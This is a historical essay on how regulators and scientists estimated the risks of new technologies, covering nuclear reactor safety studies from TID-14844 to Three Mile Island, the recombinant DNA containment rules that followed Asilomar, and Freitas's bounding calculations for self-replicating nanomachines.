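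The calculation in TID-14844 assumes that an accident has released all of the radioactive noble gases, half of the iodine and 1 per cent of the solid fission products into the containment. It also assumes that half of the released iodine sticks to surfaces and that the building leaks 0.1 per cent of its contents a day. Analysts could combine this leak with unfavourable weather to find the dose at any distance. For a person who stood at the edge of the exclusion area for two hours, the limits were 25 rem to the whole body and 300 rem to the thyroid, which absorbs iodine. The same limits applied at the outer edge of a larger zone of low population for as long as the cloud took to pass. The nearest sizeable town had to be at least a third farther from the reactor than the outer edge of that zone.

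This method assumed one release, however it came about, so the analyst did not have to know which pipe had broken or which pump had failed. It also made the exclusion zone much smaller. The AEC memo *Proposed Part 100, Appendix "A", Last Table* (1961) summarizes the draft exclusion distances, in miles, as 0.00535 times the thermal power in megawatts raised to the power two-thirds. For a 3,000-megawatt reactor, this gives 1.1 miles, compared with 17 under the 1950 rule.

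Nearly all of the difference comes from the containment building. Under the TID-14844 assumptions, about 0.002 per cent of the reactor's iodine would leak out in two hours, whereas the 1950 rule assumed that half of all the fission products would go directly into the air. The Atomic Energy Commission called the doses in its draft conservative and the distances only a starting point for evaluating a site. But the distances were conservative only if the containment stayed intact.

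Calling an accident "credible" was also a judgement about probability. An incredible accident was one too unlikely to matter, but the AEC had not said how unlikely that was or how anyone could tell. A slight difference in judged likelihood could therefore decide whether an accident got a full set of safeguards or none. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes an alternative that the British engineer F. R. Farmer proposed in 1967. Farmer wanted analysts to estimate the probability and radioactive release of each accident in a whole range, and plot them against a limit line that required accidents with larger releases to be rarer. He made the line steeper for large accidents because he thought the public minded one large accident more than many small ones.

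### The containment could fail too

In 1966 reviewers were considering two much larger reactors, at Dresden in Illinois and Indian Point in New York. They realized that if a core this large melted, it might burn through its steel vessel and then breach the containment. Engineers joked that it would keep going to China, and the problem became known as the China syndrome. TID-14844 had assumed a release that only a badly melted core could produce, inside a containment building that stayed almost leak-tight. For large reactors, both assumptions might not hold at once.

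Some of the AEC's advisers wanted stronger containments. General Electric wanted to make the emergency cooling so reliable that the core would never melt, and to have the containment requirements relaxed in return. It also argued that the AEC, in choosing which accidents to consider, had overlooked small mishaps that could grow into serious ones. Clifford Beck of the AEC replied that safety required independent lines of defence of different kinds.

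The AEC compromised. It kept the containment, but its 1967 design criteria dropped a 1965 draft's requirement that the building survive a complete failure of emergency cooling. It also moved research money from studying how molten cores behave to testing cooling systems. An industry association saw no need for research on extreme accidents, since a major meltdown "would not be permitted to occur". Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later said that engineers could no longer call severe accidents impossible, so from then on the case for reactor safety depended on their being improbable.

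Nobody had a good way to estimate those probabilities. By 1969 the AEC was worried that a reactor might fail to shut down when it needed to. Its staff put the chance at one in 1,000 each time, and General Electric put it at less than one in 400 trillion. Analysts can reach such tiny numbers by multiplying the failure rates of backup parts as if the parts failed independently. If three relays each fail once in 1,000 attempts, the calculated chance of all three failing together is one in a billion. But if one failure in 100 comes from a manufacturing defect that all three share, the chance is about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher. Such a defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany.

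### WASH-740: consequences without a probability

The Atomic Energy Commission had already published an estimate of what might happen if every safeguard failed. In 1957 Congress was considering whether the government should cover damage claims from reactor accidents beyond what private insurers would pay, and it wanted to know how large the claims could be. Brookhaven National Laboratory prepared the estimate, *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually called WASH-740. It considered a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, a sixth the size of later ones. According to Nuclear Monitor (2007), an anti-nuclear newsletter, the hypothetical site was 30 miles upwind of a major city.

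In WASH-740's worst case, the reactor suddenly lost its coolant, and both the emergency cooling and the containment failed. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* lists up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage. It calls this a "maximum credible accident", but the AEC used that term for accidents that the safeguards could withstand.

The AEC polled experts, who put the chance of such a disaster at around one in a million per reactor per year. It reported this as "exceedingly low" and declined to calculate a figure, saying that nobody would ever know the exact value. That was reasonable in 1957, when no commercial nuclear plants were operating and there were few methods for predicting how often complex equipment would fail. But it left Congress with an estimate of a huge loss and no calculated probability to weigh it against. During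 the debate, Representative Chet Holifield complained about the lack of knowledge and proposed barring the AEC from licensing a reactor against the advice of its safety committee. The House rejected his amendment and passed the insurance bill easily.

In 1964 Congress asked for an update, and the results were worse because reactors had grown. The new worst case was about 45,000 deaths. This time the AEC also asked for probabilities. One contractor used the little operating experience available to show that a major accident would happen at most once in every 500 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). That upper limit was too high to rule out two accidents a year among 1,000 reactors. A second estimate, which mixed failure data with judgement, ran from one in 100 million to one in 10 million billion per reactor-year. The AEC's staff found the estimates useless,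 and the AEC published the update only in 1973, when the threat of a lawsuit forced it to.

### Event trees and fault trees

By then the AEC had hired Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to make a proper estimate. The AEC's general manager hoped the new study would "bury" WASH-740. About 60 people worked on it for three years, at a cost of about $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the regulation of reactors when Congress broke up the AEC, published the *Reactor Safety Study*, known as WASH-1400, in 1975.

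WASH-1400, the first full-scale probabilistic risk assessment, combined event trees with fault trees. An event tree is a diagram that starts with something going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and branches on whether each safety system works or fails. A fault tree, which engineers had already used on missiles, breaks each system failure down into part failures and human errors.

Take an invented example. A pipe breaks once in 1,000 years. The emergency cooling has two pumps, either of which is enough, and each fails one time in 20. Both therefore fail one time in 400, if the failures are independent. Both pumps also draw water through one valve, which maintenance workers leave shut three times in 400. Adding the two routes gives a failure rate of about four in 400, or one in 100. If the containment then fails one time in ten, the event tree has three endings:

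| Emergency cooling | Containment | Result | Frequency per million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | Core survives | 990 |
| Fails | Holds | Core melts, little escapes | 9 |
| Fails | Fails | Large release | 1 |

The example shows why the method is useful even when the numbers are poor. The valve causes three times as many cooling system failures as the pumps do, so checking the valve would help much more than adding a third pump.

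Rasmussen's team drew trees for thousands of accident paths and added up the probabilities of those that ended in a melted core. They combined the possible releases with weather records and census data in 140,000 ways. They estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. For the 100 reactors the United States expected by about 1980, that meant one chance in 200 of a melted core each year. The most likely result of a melted core was less than one death and under $1 million of damage outside the plant. The worst case was 3,300 early deaths, with a probability of about one in a billion per reactor-year.

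These findings surprised the study's sponsors. In May 1973, before he had done much work on the fault trees, Rasmussen had told the AEC that a core melt with serious effects on health was about a one-in-a-million event, as experts had expected for two decades. WASH-1400 estimated a frequency 50 times higher for core melts of any kind, although most would do little harm outside the plant. Wellock reports that large pipe breaks and burst vessels contributed less to the risk than small leaks, human error and single causes that disabled several systems at once. The sponsors had wanted the study for public relations, so its unwelcome findings count in its favour.

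The executive summary differed in tone, saying that 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteorite was. It put the uncertainty in its probabilities at a factor of five in either direction.

### The Lewis review

Critics attacked the summary, and in 1977 the NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the method sound and thought regulators should use it more. They could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but were certain the error bounds were "greatly understated". The study's team had too little data on failures, had used some faulty statistics and had no good way to measure common causes of failure. On the other hand, it had given no credit for operators' ability to improvise in an emergency.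 Lewis told a television interviewer (*Nuclear Reactors*, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report) that the findings might be right, but there was no way to measure whether they were.

Rasmussen's team had conceded that it could not prove it had found every accident path, but thought it unlikely that it had missed an important one. Lewis and colleagues replied that no set of trees can be complete in a mathematical sense, so the result of any analysis of this kind is open to doubt. They were also unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little to the risk as the study claimed.

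Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* agreed that the error bars in WASH-1400 were far too narrow, but judged that the report's estimate of the average risk was probably 12 times too high.

On 18 January 1979 the NRC accepted the criticisms. In a statement to Congress, its chairman, Hendrie (1979), withdrew the commission's endorsement of the executive summary and said the commission no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable. The commission still supported wider use of the method.

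### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down as designed. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and then stuck open, and cooling water drained away. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the signal to close had been sent. The emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators thought there was too much water in the system and reduced the flow. Heat from the fission products then melted about half the core. The containment held, and very little radioactivity reached the public.

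The Three Mile Island accident was a small leak made worse by human error, and WASH-1400 had ranked both among the main contributors to risk. Its fault trees included rates for mistakes by operators and maintenance workers, but they did not foresee that a trained crew would misread its instruments and turn down pumps that were working. The study had also examined only two plants, neither of the same make as Three Mile Island.

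Regulators had done little with the finding. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect small leaks, human error and transients (disturbances that require a reactor to shut down). A more direct warning had come in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators also turned down the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at low power and came to no serious harm. Engineers at the company that had built both reactors proposed clearer instructions for operators, but the company had not sent them out by the time of the accident.

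One accident is a poor test of WASH-1400's predicted frequency of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. American power reactors have now run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years, and Three Mile Island is the only core melt at a plant of the type that WASH-1400 covered. The observed rate is therefore about one in 5,000, four times the prediction. But if the prediction was right, the chance of at least one melt in that time was still about 22 per cent. If the true frequency was one-twelfth of the prediction, as the Science Applications comparison might suggest, the chance was about 2 per cent.

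Worldwide experience suggests a higher rate. In about 20,000 reactor-years of commercial operation, five cores have melted in three major accidents: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. At the WASH-1400 frequency there should have been about one. Chernobyl is a poor test of the study because its design was very different. The Fukushima reactors were close relatives of one of the study's two plants, and they melted after an earthquake and a tsunami knocked out power to their cooling systems, a type of common-cause failure that Lewis and colleagues thought the study had handled badly. One melted core per 4,000 reactor-years is at the edge of the study's factor-of-five uncertainty range.

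Analysts still report risk in this form. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* gives the example of 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, or one accident in 26,316 years. The last few digits of 26,316 are clearly meaningless.

### The foresight tests

All of these warnings were written before Three Mile Island, though the AEC did not publish the 1965 update of WASH-740. Some were much easier to test against events than others. WASH-740 described what would happen if every barrier failed but did not calculate how often that would happen, so a century without such an accident would not refute it. WASH-1400 estimated the frequency of core melts and ranked their causes. Events have tested both, and the ranking has held up better than the estimate.

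General Electric and the AEC had each been half right about the mechanism in the dispute that followed the 1966 reviews. The company had said that small mishaps could lead to a serious accident, and in 1979 one did. The AEC had insisted on keeping a separate physical barrier in case the cooling failed, and that barrier protected the public. Designers had sized it for a large pipe break, but it also worked in an accident that began with a stuck valve. A safeguard that does not depend on how an accident unfolds can make up for some ignorance about how accidents might unfold, provided the accident does not also destroy the safeguard.

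The exclusion rule and the maximum credible accident changed decisions immediately because regulators built them into site selection and plant design. WASH-1400 did not change decisions until after the Three Mile Island accident, when, according to Wellock, the NRC drew on its findings. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* describes increasingly strict safety standards between 1979 and 1985.

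False alarms can do harm. Strict use of the 1950 rule would have kept reactors away from most of their customers, and money spent on a containment building that never faces an accident buys only insurance. WASH-740 damaged public trust in the industry, and Dixy Lee Ray, who chaired the AEC in its last years, called it an "albatross around our necks". False reassurance did harm too. The executive summary of WASH-1400 was meant to calm the public, but the dispute over it helped to discredit the study just before its most useful finding was needed.

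## Recombinant DNA and containment matched to estimated risk, 1973–1982

Reactor regulators knew what their barriers had to contain because scientists could measure how deadly fission products were. Biologists who learned to move genes between species in the early 1970s could not tell whether the organisms they made would be dangerous. They still used barriers, and chose each barrier's strength by guessing how harmful the organism might be.

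Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have joined from different sources. They use an enzyme that cuts DNA at particular points and leaves sticky ends, so that fragments from any two species will join. A researcher attaches a foreign fragment to a vector, usually a virus or a plasmid (a small ring of DNA found in bacteria), and puts the vector into a host cell. The host then copies the foreign DNA as it multiplies. The usual host was K-12, a strain of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* that laboratories had grown since the 1920s. Other strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut.

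### What the biologists feared

Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, traces the controversy to an experiment that Paul Berg of Stanford University planned in 1971. Berg wanted to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and his team considered putting the hybrid into E. coli. Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory telephoned to object that this would put a tumour virus's genes into a bacterium that grows in people. Berg postponed that part of the work. SV40 had contaminated early polio vaccine, and a conference in January 1973 found no sign of extra cancers among the several million people who had received that vaccine, though a fuller search was needed.

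That June, Herbert Boyer told another conference that he and his colleagues had joined two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics. The participants voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the academy asked Berg to lead a committee.

In July 1974 the committee published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The second would link DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. The committee feared that E. coli might carry such DNA into the human gut and pass it to other bacteria. The eleven signatories, who included Boyer and James Watson, admitted that they were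 judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause might prevent some worthwhile experiments.

### An event tree without frequencies

To start an epidemic, a recombinant organism had to escape, survive among wild competitors or pass its new DNA to one of them, make something harmful, and spread from person to person. An analyst could have drawn these steps as an event tree like those in the reactor study of 1975, but would have had almost no frequencies to assign to the branches.

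In its *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976), the National Institutes of Health (NIH) expected that foreign genes would usually burden a bacterium and slow its growth. NIH calculated that a new organism that made up 90 per cent of a population but grew 10 per cent more slowly than its natural counterpart would fall to one in a million within 207 generations, or less than nine days at one generation an hour. But a gene for antibiotic resistance could give the new organism the advantage in a patient taking the drug, and so could a gene for digesting an otherwise unused nutrient.

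It was also unclear whether bacteria could use animal genes. One yeast gene seemed to work in E. coli, but most attempts with genes from more complex organisms had failed. A bacterium given a random fragment of mouse DNA had unknown abilities, since the fragment might contain genes that nobody had identified. Fredrickson, who directed NIH from 1975, points out that the experiments most likely to settle these questions were among those scientists had agreed not to do.

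### Asilomar, February 1975

The letter had also called for an international meeting, which took place at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. The *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues) reports 155 participants, including 21 from the press. Most of the others were doing such research, planned to do it, or could advise on its hazards.

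Few of the participants knew much about epidemics. Fredrickson recounts that Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in gut infections, asked one panel to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that cause epidemic disease. The panel members sheepishly admitted that they had too little experience. Anderson and a colleague also presented evidence that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, but the debate moved too fast for the participants to absorb such findings.

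Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, argued for biological containment, which means using hosts and vectors too weak to survive outside a laboratory. This would allow research to restart without putting every experiment in a maximum-containment laboratory. The organisers spent the last night drafting a statement, and in the morning the participants voted by show of hands to resume most work with safeguards. Four or five people voted against the statement as a whole, including Watson, who now wanted the pause to end without such detailed restrictions.

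*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) gives the central rule that containment should "match, as closely as possible, the estimated risk". The organisers expected these estimates to be "difficult and intuitive at first", so they wanted strict protection at the start, which scientists could adjust as they learned more.

### How the 1976 guidelines worked

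NIH immediately adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules and issued its own, stricter guidelines in June 1976. Maxine Singer, one of the Asilomar organisers, explained them in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (1977).

NIH first ruled out experiments whose consequences might be too severe if containment failed. Researchers could not use DNA from the more dangerous pathogens, clone genes for potent toxins such as botulinum, or release recombinant organisms into the environment. They also needed special permission to grow more than 10 litres of a culture known to make a harmful product. Britain's guidelines, published the same year, banned no experiments.

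NIH ranked the remaining experiments by guessed hazard. DNA from species closely related to humans ranked high because its genes were more likely to work in people and because it might contain viruses that infect them. A mixture of unidentified fragments ranked above a purified gene. DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes with E. coli ranked low, since nature had probably tried those combinations. The rank determined two levels of containment, one physical and one biological:

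| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary good practice on an open bench |
| P2 | Limited access during experiments; safety cabinets for work that makes a lot of airborne droplets |
| P3 | Controlled access, inward airflow, and safety cabinets for all work with open vessels |
| P4 | A sealed building or suite with airlocks, showers, and treatment of air and waste |
| EK1 | Standard K-12 with a vector that does not readily spread |
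| EK2 | A weakened host or vector; in laboratory tests, no more than one in 100 million cells may keep the vector's genes alive outside special conditions |
| EK3 | An EK2 system that has also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates |

The P levels resembled existing precautions for known pathogens. They are closely related to today's biosafety levels, on which AI companies modelled their AI safety levels.

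At the EK2 survival rate of one in 100 million, accidents in which a worker swallowed 1,000 bacteria would leave an average of one survivor with the foreign DNA per 100,000 accidents. Ten litres of dense culture holds roughly 10 trillion bacteria. If all of it escaped, the same rate would leave 100,000 survivors, so even a very good biological barrier could fail at large volumes. Both results assume that bacteria die as readily in a gut or a sewer as they do in the test.

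### A chicken gene under the 1976 rules

Suppose that in early 1977 a laboratory wants to isolate the chicken gene for ovalbumin, the main protein in egg white. It plans a "shotgun" experiment, which means cutting up all of the chicken's DNA, inserting the fragments into bacteria, and searching for the one bacterium with the right gene. Singer's tables give the containment for each source of DNA in such an experiment, including these:

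| Source of DNA | Required containment |
|---|---|
| Primates | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |
| Other mammals; birds | P3 and EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 and EK2 |
| Plants with no known pathogen or toxin | P2 and EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that exchange genes with E. coli | P1 and EK1 |

The laboratory therefore needs a P3 room and an EK2 host and vector. By January 1977 NIH had certified only a few EK2 systems. One of these paired a plasmid with χ1776, a strain that Roy Curtiss's group at the University of Alabama had disabled so that it could not build its cell wall without a chemical supplied by the laboratory. The institution's biohazard committee has to certify the room, and the NIH reviewers of the grant application check the researcher's estimate of the hazard.

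If the laboratory can purify the gene to 99 per cent of the DNA by weight before inserting it, and show that no harmful genes are present, it may relax either barrier by one step, to P2 and EK2 or to P3 and EK1. If it does the shotgun experiment instead, finds the bacterium carrying the gene and shows through thorough characterization that the foreign DNA is harmless, it may continue with that bacterium's descendants at P2 and EK1. A laboratory working with monkey DNA would have to begin at P4, since nobody had yet produced an EK3 system.

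The procedure required only that hazards be ranked. NIH could say that chicken DNA was probably more worrying than frog DNA without knowing how dangerous either was, or whether both were harmless. Its staff conceded that the limited data could have supported other rankings.

### Testing the guesses

In June 1977 about 50 scientists, including specialists in infectious disease and epidemiology, met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether foreign DNA could turn *E. coli* K-12 into an epidemic organism. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published the proceedings as *Risk Assessment of Recombinant DNA Experimentation with E. coli K12*. After decades in laboratories, K-12 had lost features that help other strains settle in the gut, and it normally disappeared from volunteers within days. Researchers had given it genes from disease-causing bacteria without making it cause disease. The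 chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, reported unanimous agreement that inserting DNA could not turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen.

That was narrower than a finding that the research was safe. Some participants complained that the summary understated the possibility that K-12 would pass its plasmids to hardier bacteria in the gut. Fredrickson notes that a working group had already made similar calculations about K-12 for Asilomar, so part of the delay arose because the conference did not use what specialists knew.

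Another guess, that bacteria could make proteins from animal DNA, failed for a reason nobody at Asilomar had known. In 1977 biologists discovered that many animal genes contain long interruptions, which animal cells remove when they read the gene but bacteria can't. The gene for ovalbumin, the main protein in egg white, was one of the first examples, so bacteria given that gene straight from chicken DNA probably would not make the protein. Bacteria can still make many animal proteins if researchers first prepare an uninterrupted copy of the gene.

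Israel, Chan, Rowe and Martin (1979), working at NIH, did the kind of experiment that the Berg letter had asked scientists to defer. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice so easily that a tiny dose produces detectable antibodies. They inserted its genome into a plasmid, put the plasmid into χ1776, and gave mice the live bacteria by mouth or injection. None of the mice became infected with polyoma. Purified plasmid DNA with one copy of the viral genome did not infect mice either, unless the researchers first cut the viral DNA out of the plasmid.

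A companion experiment used lambda, a virus that infects bacteria, as the vector. When lambda carried two copies of the polyoma genes end to end, injecting it infected some mice, probably because the copies could recombine and release a complete viral genome. It was far less infectious than polyoma itself. The NIH team concluded that cloning polyoma in E. coli had made it much less dangerous. That December, Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon argued in *Nature* that the experiments had not ruled out the risk. Polyoma does not normally travel inside a bacterial virus, so even a weak infection showed that the technique could create a new route of infection.

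The polyoma result deserves considerable weight because the researchers had made harm easy to produce and detect, but it concerned only one virus in one species. Other tests were less reassuring about the barriers because some disabled strains survived in human volunteers at higher levels than expected.

### Relaxing the rules

Fredrickson says that NIH did not substantially relax the Asilomar restrictions until the end of 1978, a year and a half after Falmouth. The revised guidelines of January 1979 greatly reduced the containment required for work with K-12. The National Library of Medicine's note to *Excerpt from Donald S. Fredrickson's diary* attributes the change to a growing recognition that these experiments did not pose the environmental hazards scientists had feared. A year later, NIH allowed most K-12 experiments at P1, on an open bench.

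In 1981 David Baltimore, one of the Asilomar organisers, and the biologist Allan Campbell proposed making the guidelines voluntary. NIH's advisory committee rejected this but supported simpler rules, and in April 1982 NIH replaced its remaining outright bans with case-by-case review. The original guidelines had applied only to NIH-funded research, but other federal agencies later agreed to require compliance from the scientists they supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982). The guidelines were still not law, and agencies enforced them through their control of research money.

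### The price of a false alarm

Berg had publicly revised his view of the danger by the end of 1977. Watson went further and ridiculed the letter he had signed. The research has since produced no known epidemic, but the years of strict containment are weak evidence of safety, because the barriers might have contained a dangerous organism. The years after 1980 are stronger evidence, because laboratories worldwide grew recombinant K-12 on open benches and the feared harm still did not appear.

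The warning does well on the foresight tests for timing and specificity. Berg's committee published it when the technique was about a year old, and named a host, two kinds of DNA and a route through the human gut. Specialists could therefore check the mechanism, and they found it very unlikely for the K-12 strain of E. coli. The containment levels were much harder to refute, because assigning an experiment to P3 did not involve predicting how often P2 would fail.

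Because of the warning, scientists observed a voluntary international pause for about seven months, built P3 laboratories and developed safer strains. These measures took time and money. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene had to take its work to a maximum-containment laboratory at Porton Down in England. Fredrickson describes five years of recrimination, with court cases, angry town meetings and bills in Congress. But the delay did not prevent the main benefits. NIH had listed human insulin as a speculative application in 1976, and in October 1982 the US drug regulator approved insulin made by recombinant E. coli.

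The alarm was fairly easy to correct because NIH could change the rules without new legislation. In 1976 the agency had argued against putting containment requirements into law for this reason. In *Nature* in 2008, Berg emphasized that scientists had also won public trust by raising the concern themselves. That may be true in the long run, but many people in the late 1970s did not trust them.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) says that people sometimes cite Asilomar as a case of scientists identifying the dangers of an emerging technology and acting in time. The institute, which studies risks from AI, commissioned a case study to check that account. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) drew on primary sources and interviews with Berg, Baltimore and the geneticist George Church. Scientists did act early but, judging by later evidence, they probably did not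 avert a disaster.

The procedure may still have been reasonable. In 1975 nobody could rule out severe and irreversible harm, and strict containment gave researchers time to investigate the risk. If K-12 had been able to start an epidemic, the same rules would have reduced the number of people exposed. The organisers' clearer mistake was giving infectious-disease specialists such a small part at the start, because they might have shortened the period of strict rules by a year or two.

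### Questions left off the agenda

The organisers deliberately concentrated on accidents and kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the main agenda. At an evening session on law and ethics, lawyers mostly warned the scientists about regulation and liability. Baltimore asked the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency whether the Biological Weapons Convention covered weapons made with recombinant DNA, and NIH printed the agency's reply confirming that it did. The Soviet Union still secretly applied the new genetics to weapons despite the treaty. Deliberate misuse became a central concern only in later work on synthetic biology.

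Critics also objected to who was deciding. During the conference, members of the activist group Science for the People circulated a letter asking for the pause to continue until the public had a say, but the participants never formally discussed it. The group's *Dealing With Experts* later questioned the research's promised benefits and probable uses as well as its accidental hazards. The containment tables could not answer questions about the uses, because a treatment or a crop can have unwelcome social effects even if no organism escapes. A US presidential commission addressed the social and ethical issues of human genetic engineering separately, in *Splicing Life* (1982).

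Containment also offered little guidance for organisms that people intended to release. NIH postponed this problem in 1976 by banning releases. The problem returned as a main theme in February 2025, when scientists, lawyers and others met at Asilomar to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*, an account by one of that theme's organisers, argues that the approach that came out of the 1975 conference treated physical containment as equivalent to safety. That equivalence no longer necessarily holds for a genetically modified crop or a microbe designed to clean up pollution, since neither can serve its purpose behind a barrier.

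## Self-replicating nanomachines and hazards derived from physical law, 1986–2008

In 1986 K. Eric Drexler, then a research affiliate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned about machines that nobody could build. Nobody could therefore test their dangers by experiment, as biologists could with recombinant DNA by growing the organisms and feeding them to mice. Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* described molecular assemblers, devices that would make things by moving reactive molecules into exact positions. An assembler that could make almost anything could also make another assembler. Drexler wrote that runaway copies could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", a danger that became known as grey goo.

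Parts of the grey goo idea were older than Drexler's book. In the 1940s and 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann showed that a machine could in principle carry everything it needed to copy itself. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, trace the safety worry back at least to a 1972 lecture by the physicist Freeman Dyson. Grey goo took up only two paragraphs and a footnote of Drexler's book, according to Nanowerk's *Gray Goo*, but magazines soon spread the idea.

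### Exploratory engineering

Drexler calls his method exploratory engineering. The analyst picks a machine that current tools cannot make, designs it using only well-understood physics, and leaves wide margins for uncertainty. The design can be clumsy and expensive because nobody will build it, and it only has to show that a machine of that kind would work. In a passage collected in Goodreads' *Radical Abundance Quotes*, Drexler says that exploratory engineering aims at "confident knowledge", whereas conventional engineering aims at competitive products.

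His model is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian who had worked out by 1903 that a rocket burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen could reach orbit. The calculation rests on one equation:

gain in speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass at launch ÷ mass when empty)

A good hydrogen engine expels its exhaust at about 4.4 kilometres per second. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. The launch mass must therefore be about 8.5 times the empty mass, so 88 per cent of the rocket is propellant. That is difficult but plausible, especially if the rocket drops its empty tanks on the way up. Fourmilab's review of Drexler's *Radical Abundance* points out that Tsiolkovsky had no idea how to build the engines, tanks or guidance. In a post quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), Drexler says that engineers could estimate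 the strength and weight of large aluminium structures before anyone could make them.

Exploratory engineering can show that something is possible, but not when it will happen, who will do it or what form it will take. Tsiolkovsky could not have predicted from his equation that the first satellite was 54 years away, that the Soviet Union would launch it on a converted missile, or that the missile would burn kerosene. *Physical Law and the Future of Nanotechnology* (2013), the Oxford Martin School's summary of a lecture by Drexler, acknowledges that the method answers only a "limited yet illuminating range of questions".

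The 1946 bounding calculation exaggerated the danger of igniting the air. Exploratory engineering instead understates what future engineers could do, in order to show that a machine is possible. It can therefore identify a hazard, but it cannot estimate the risk because it does not give a probability.

### The premises behind grey goo

The warning needs six things to be true:

1. Machines can build complex objects by positioning reactive molecules.
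2. Such a machine can copy itself.
3. Some version of it can live outdoors on natural materials and energy.
4. It can outcompete living things, because engineers can use tougher materials and better solar collectors than evolution has produced.
5. Its numbers can grow faster than people can respond.
6. Somebody will build one and let it loose.

Living cells already do the first three things in their own way. They assemble proteins molecule by molecule, and bacteria copy themselves in ponds. Drexler's more technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992), used physics to argue that machines could do such work faster and with stronger materials. Physics cannot determine whether anyone would build and release a replicator, because that depends on people's choices.

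In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, brought the warning to a much larger audience with an essay in *Wired*, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Joy argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics differed from nuclear weapons because their products could multiply. Drexler had proposed defending the biosphere with a shield of other nanomachines, but Joy feared that the shield might attack living things. He concluded that people should give up the most dangerous lines of research. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives the standard reply that a ban would fail and would mainly slow down the responsible groups who might develop defences.

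### Freitas's calculation

That spring Robert Freitas, a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, tried to estimate the danger in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). He assumed that someone had built a replicator that could digest any living thing, and asked how fast its descendants could consume the biosphere.

He estimated that the smallest plausible replicator would have about 70 million atoms and a mass of 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms. It would take about 100 seconds to build a copy, he calculated from the speed of a molecular arm that Drexler had designed, while the fastest bacteria need 15 to 20 minutes. All life on Earth weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, of which 23 per cent is carbon, so machines made mostly of carbon could reach a total mass of about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms.

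The total mass would have to double about 109 times to reach its final value, about 7 × 10³² times the mass of the first machine. At 100 seconds per doubling, this would take about three hours. In Freitas's own formula, each new part starts work before its machine is complete, so the time is just over two hours. In the three-hour case, the machines would still have less than 2 per cent of their final mass ten minutes before the end.

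Self-replicating nanomachines released at one site and carried by the wind would need about a month to cover the globe, though releasing them at 10,000 well-spaced sites would cut this to six hours. A laboratory accident would therefore spread much more slowly than a planned attack. Some existing designs also use far more sulphur than living things contain, and collecting it could make replication up to 41 times slower.

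The tightest limit is waste heat. Freitas used Drexler's estimate that machines not designed for efficiency would give off about 100 megajoules for each kilogram they built. For the whole biomass, that comes to 5 × 10²³ joules, which he used as the heat released in the last doubling. If that doubling took 100 seconds, the Earth's surface would reach about 3,700 kelvin, and the biomass the machines feed on would burn long before then.

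To stay at a given temperature, the planet has to radiate the machines' heat as well as the sunlight it absorbs. With T in kelvin, the shortest possible last doubling, in seconds, is

t = 5 × 10²³ ÷ (2.8 × 10⁷ × T⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷)

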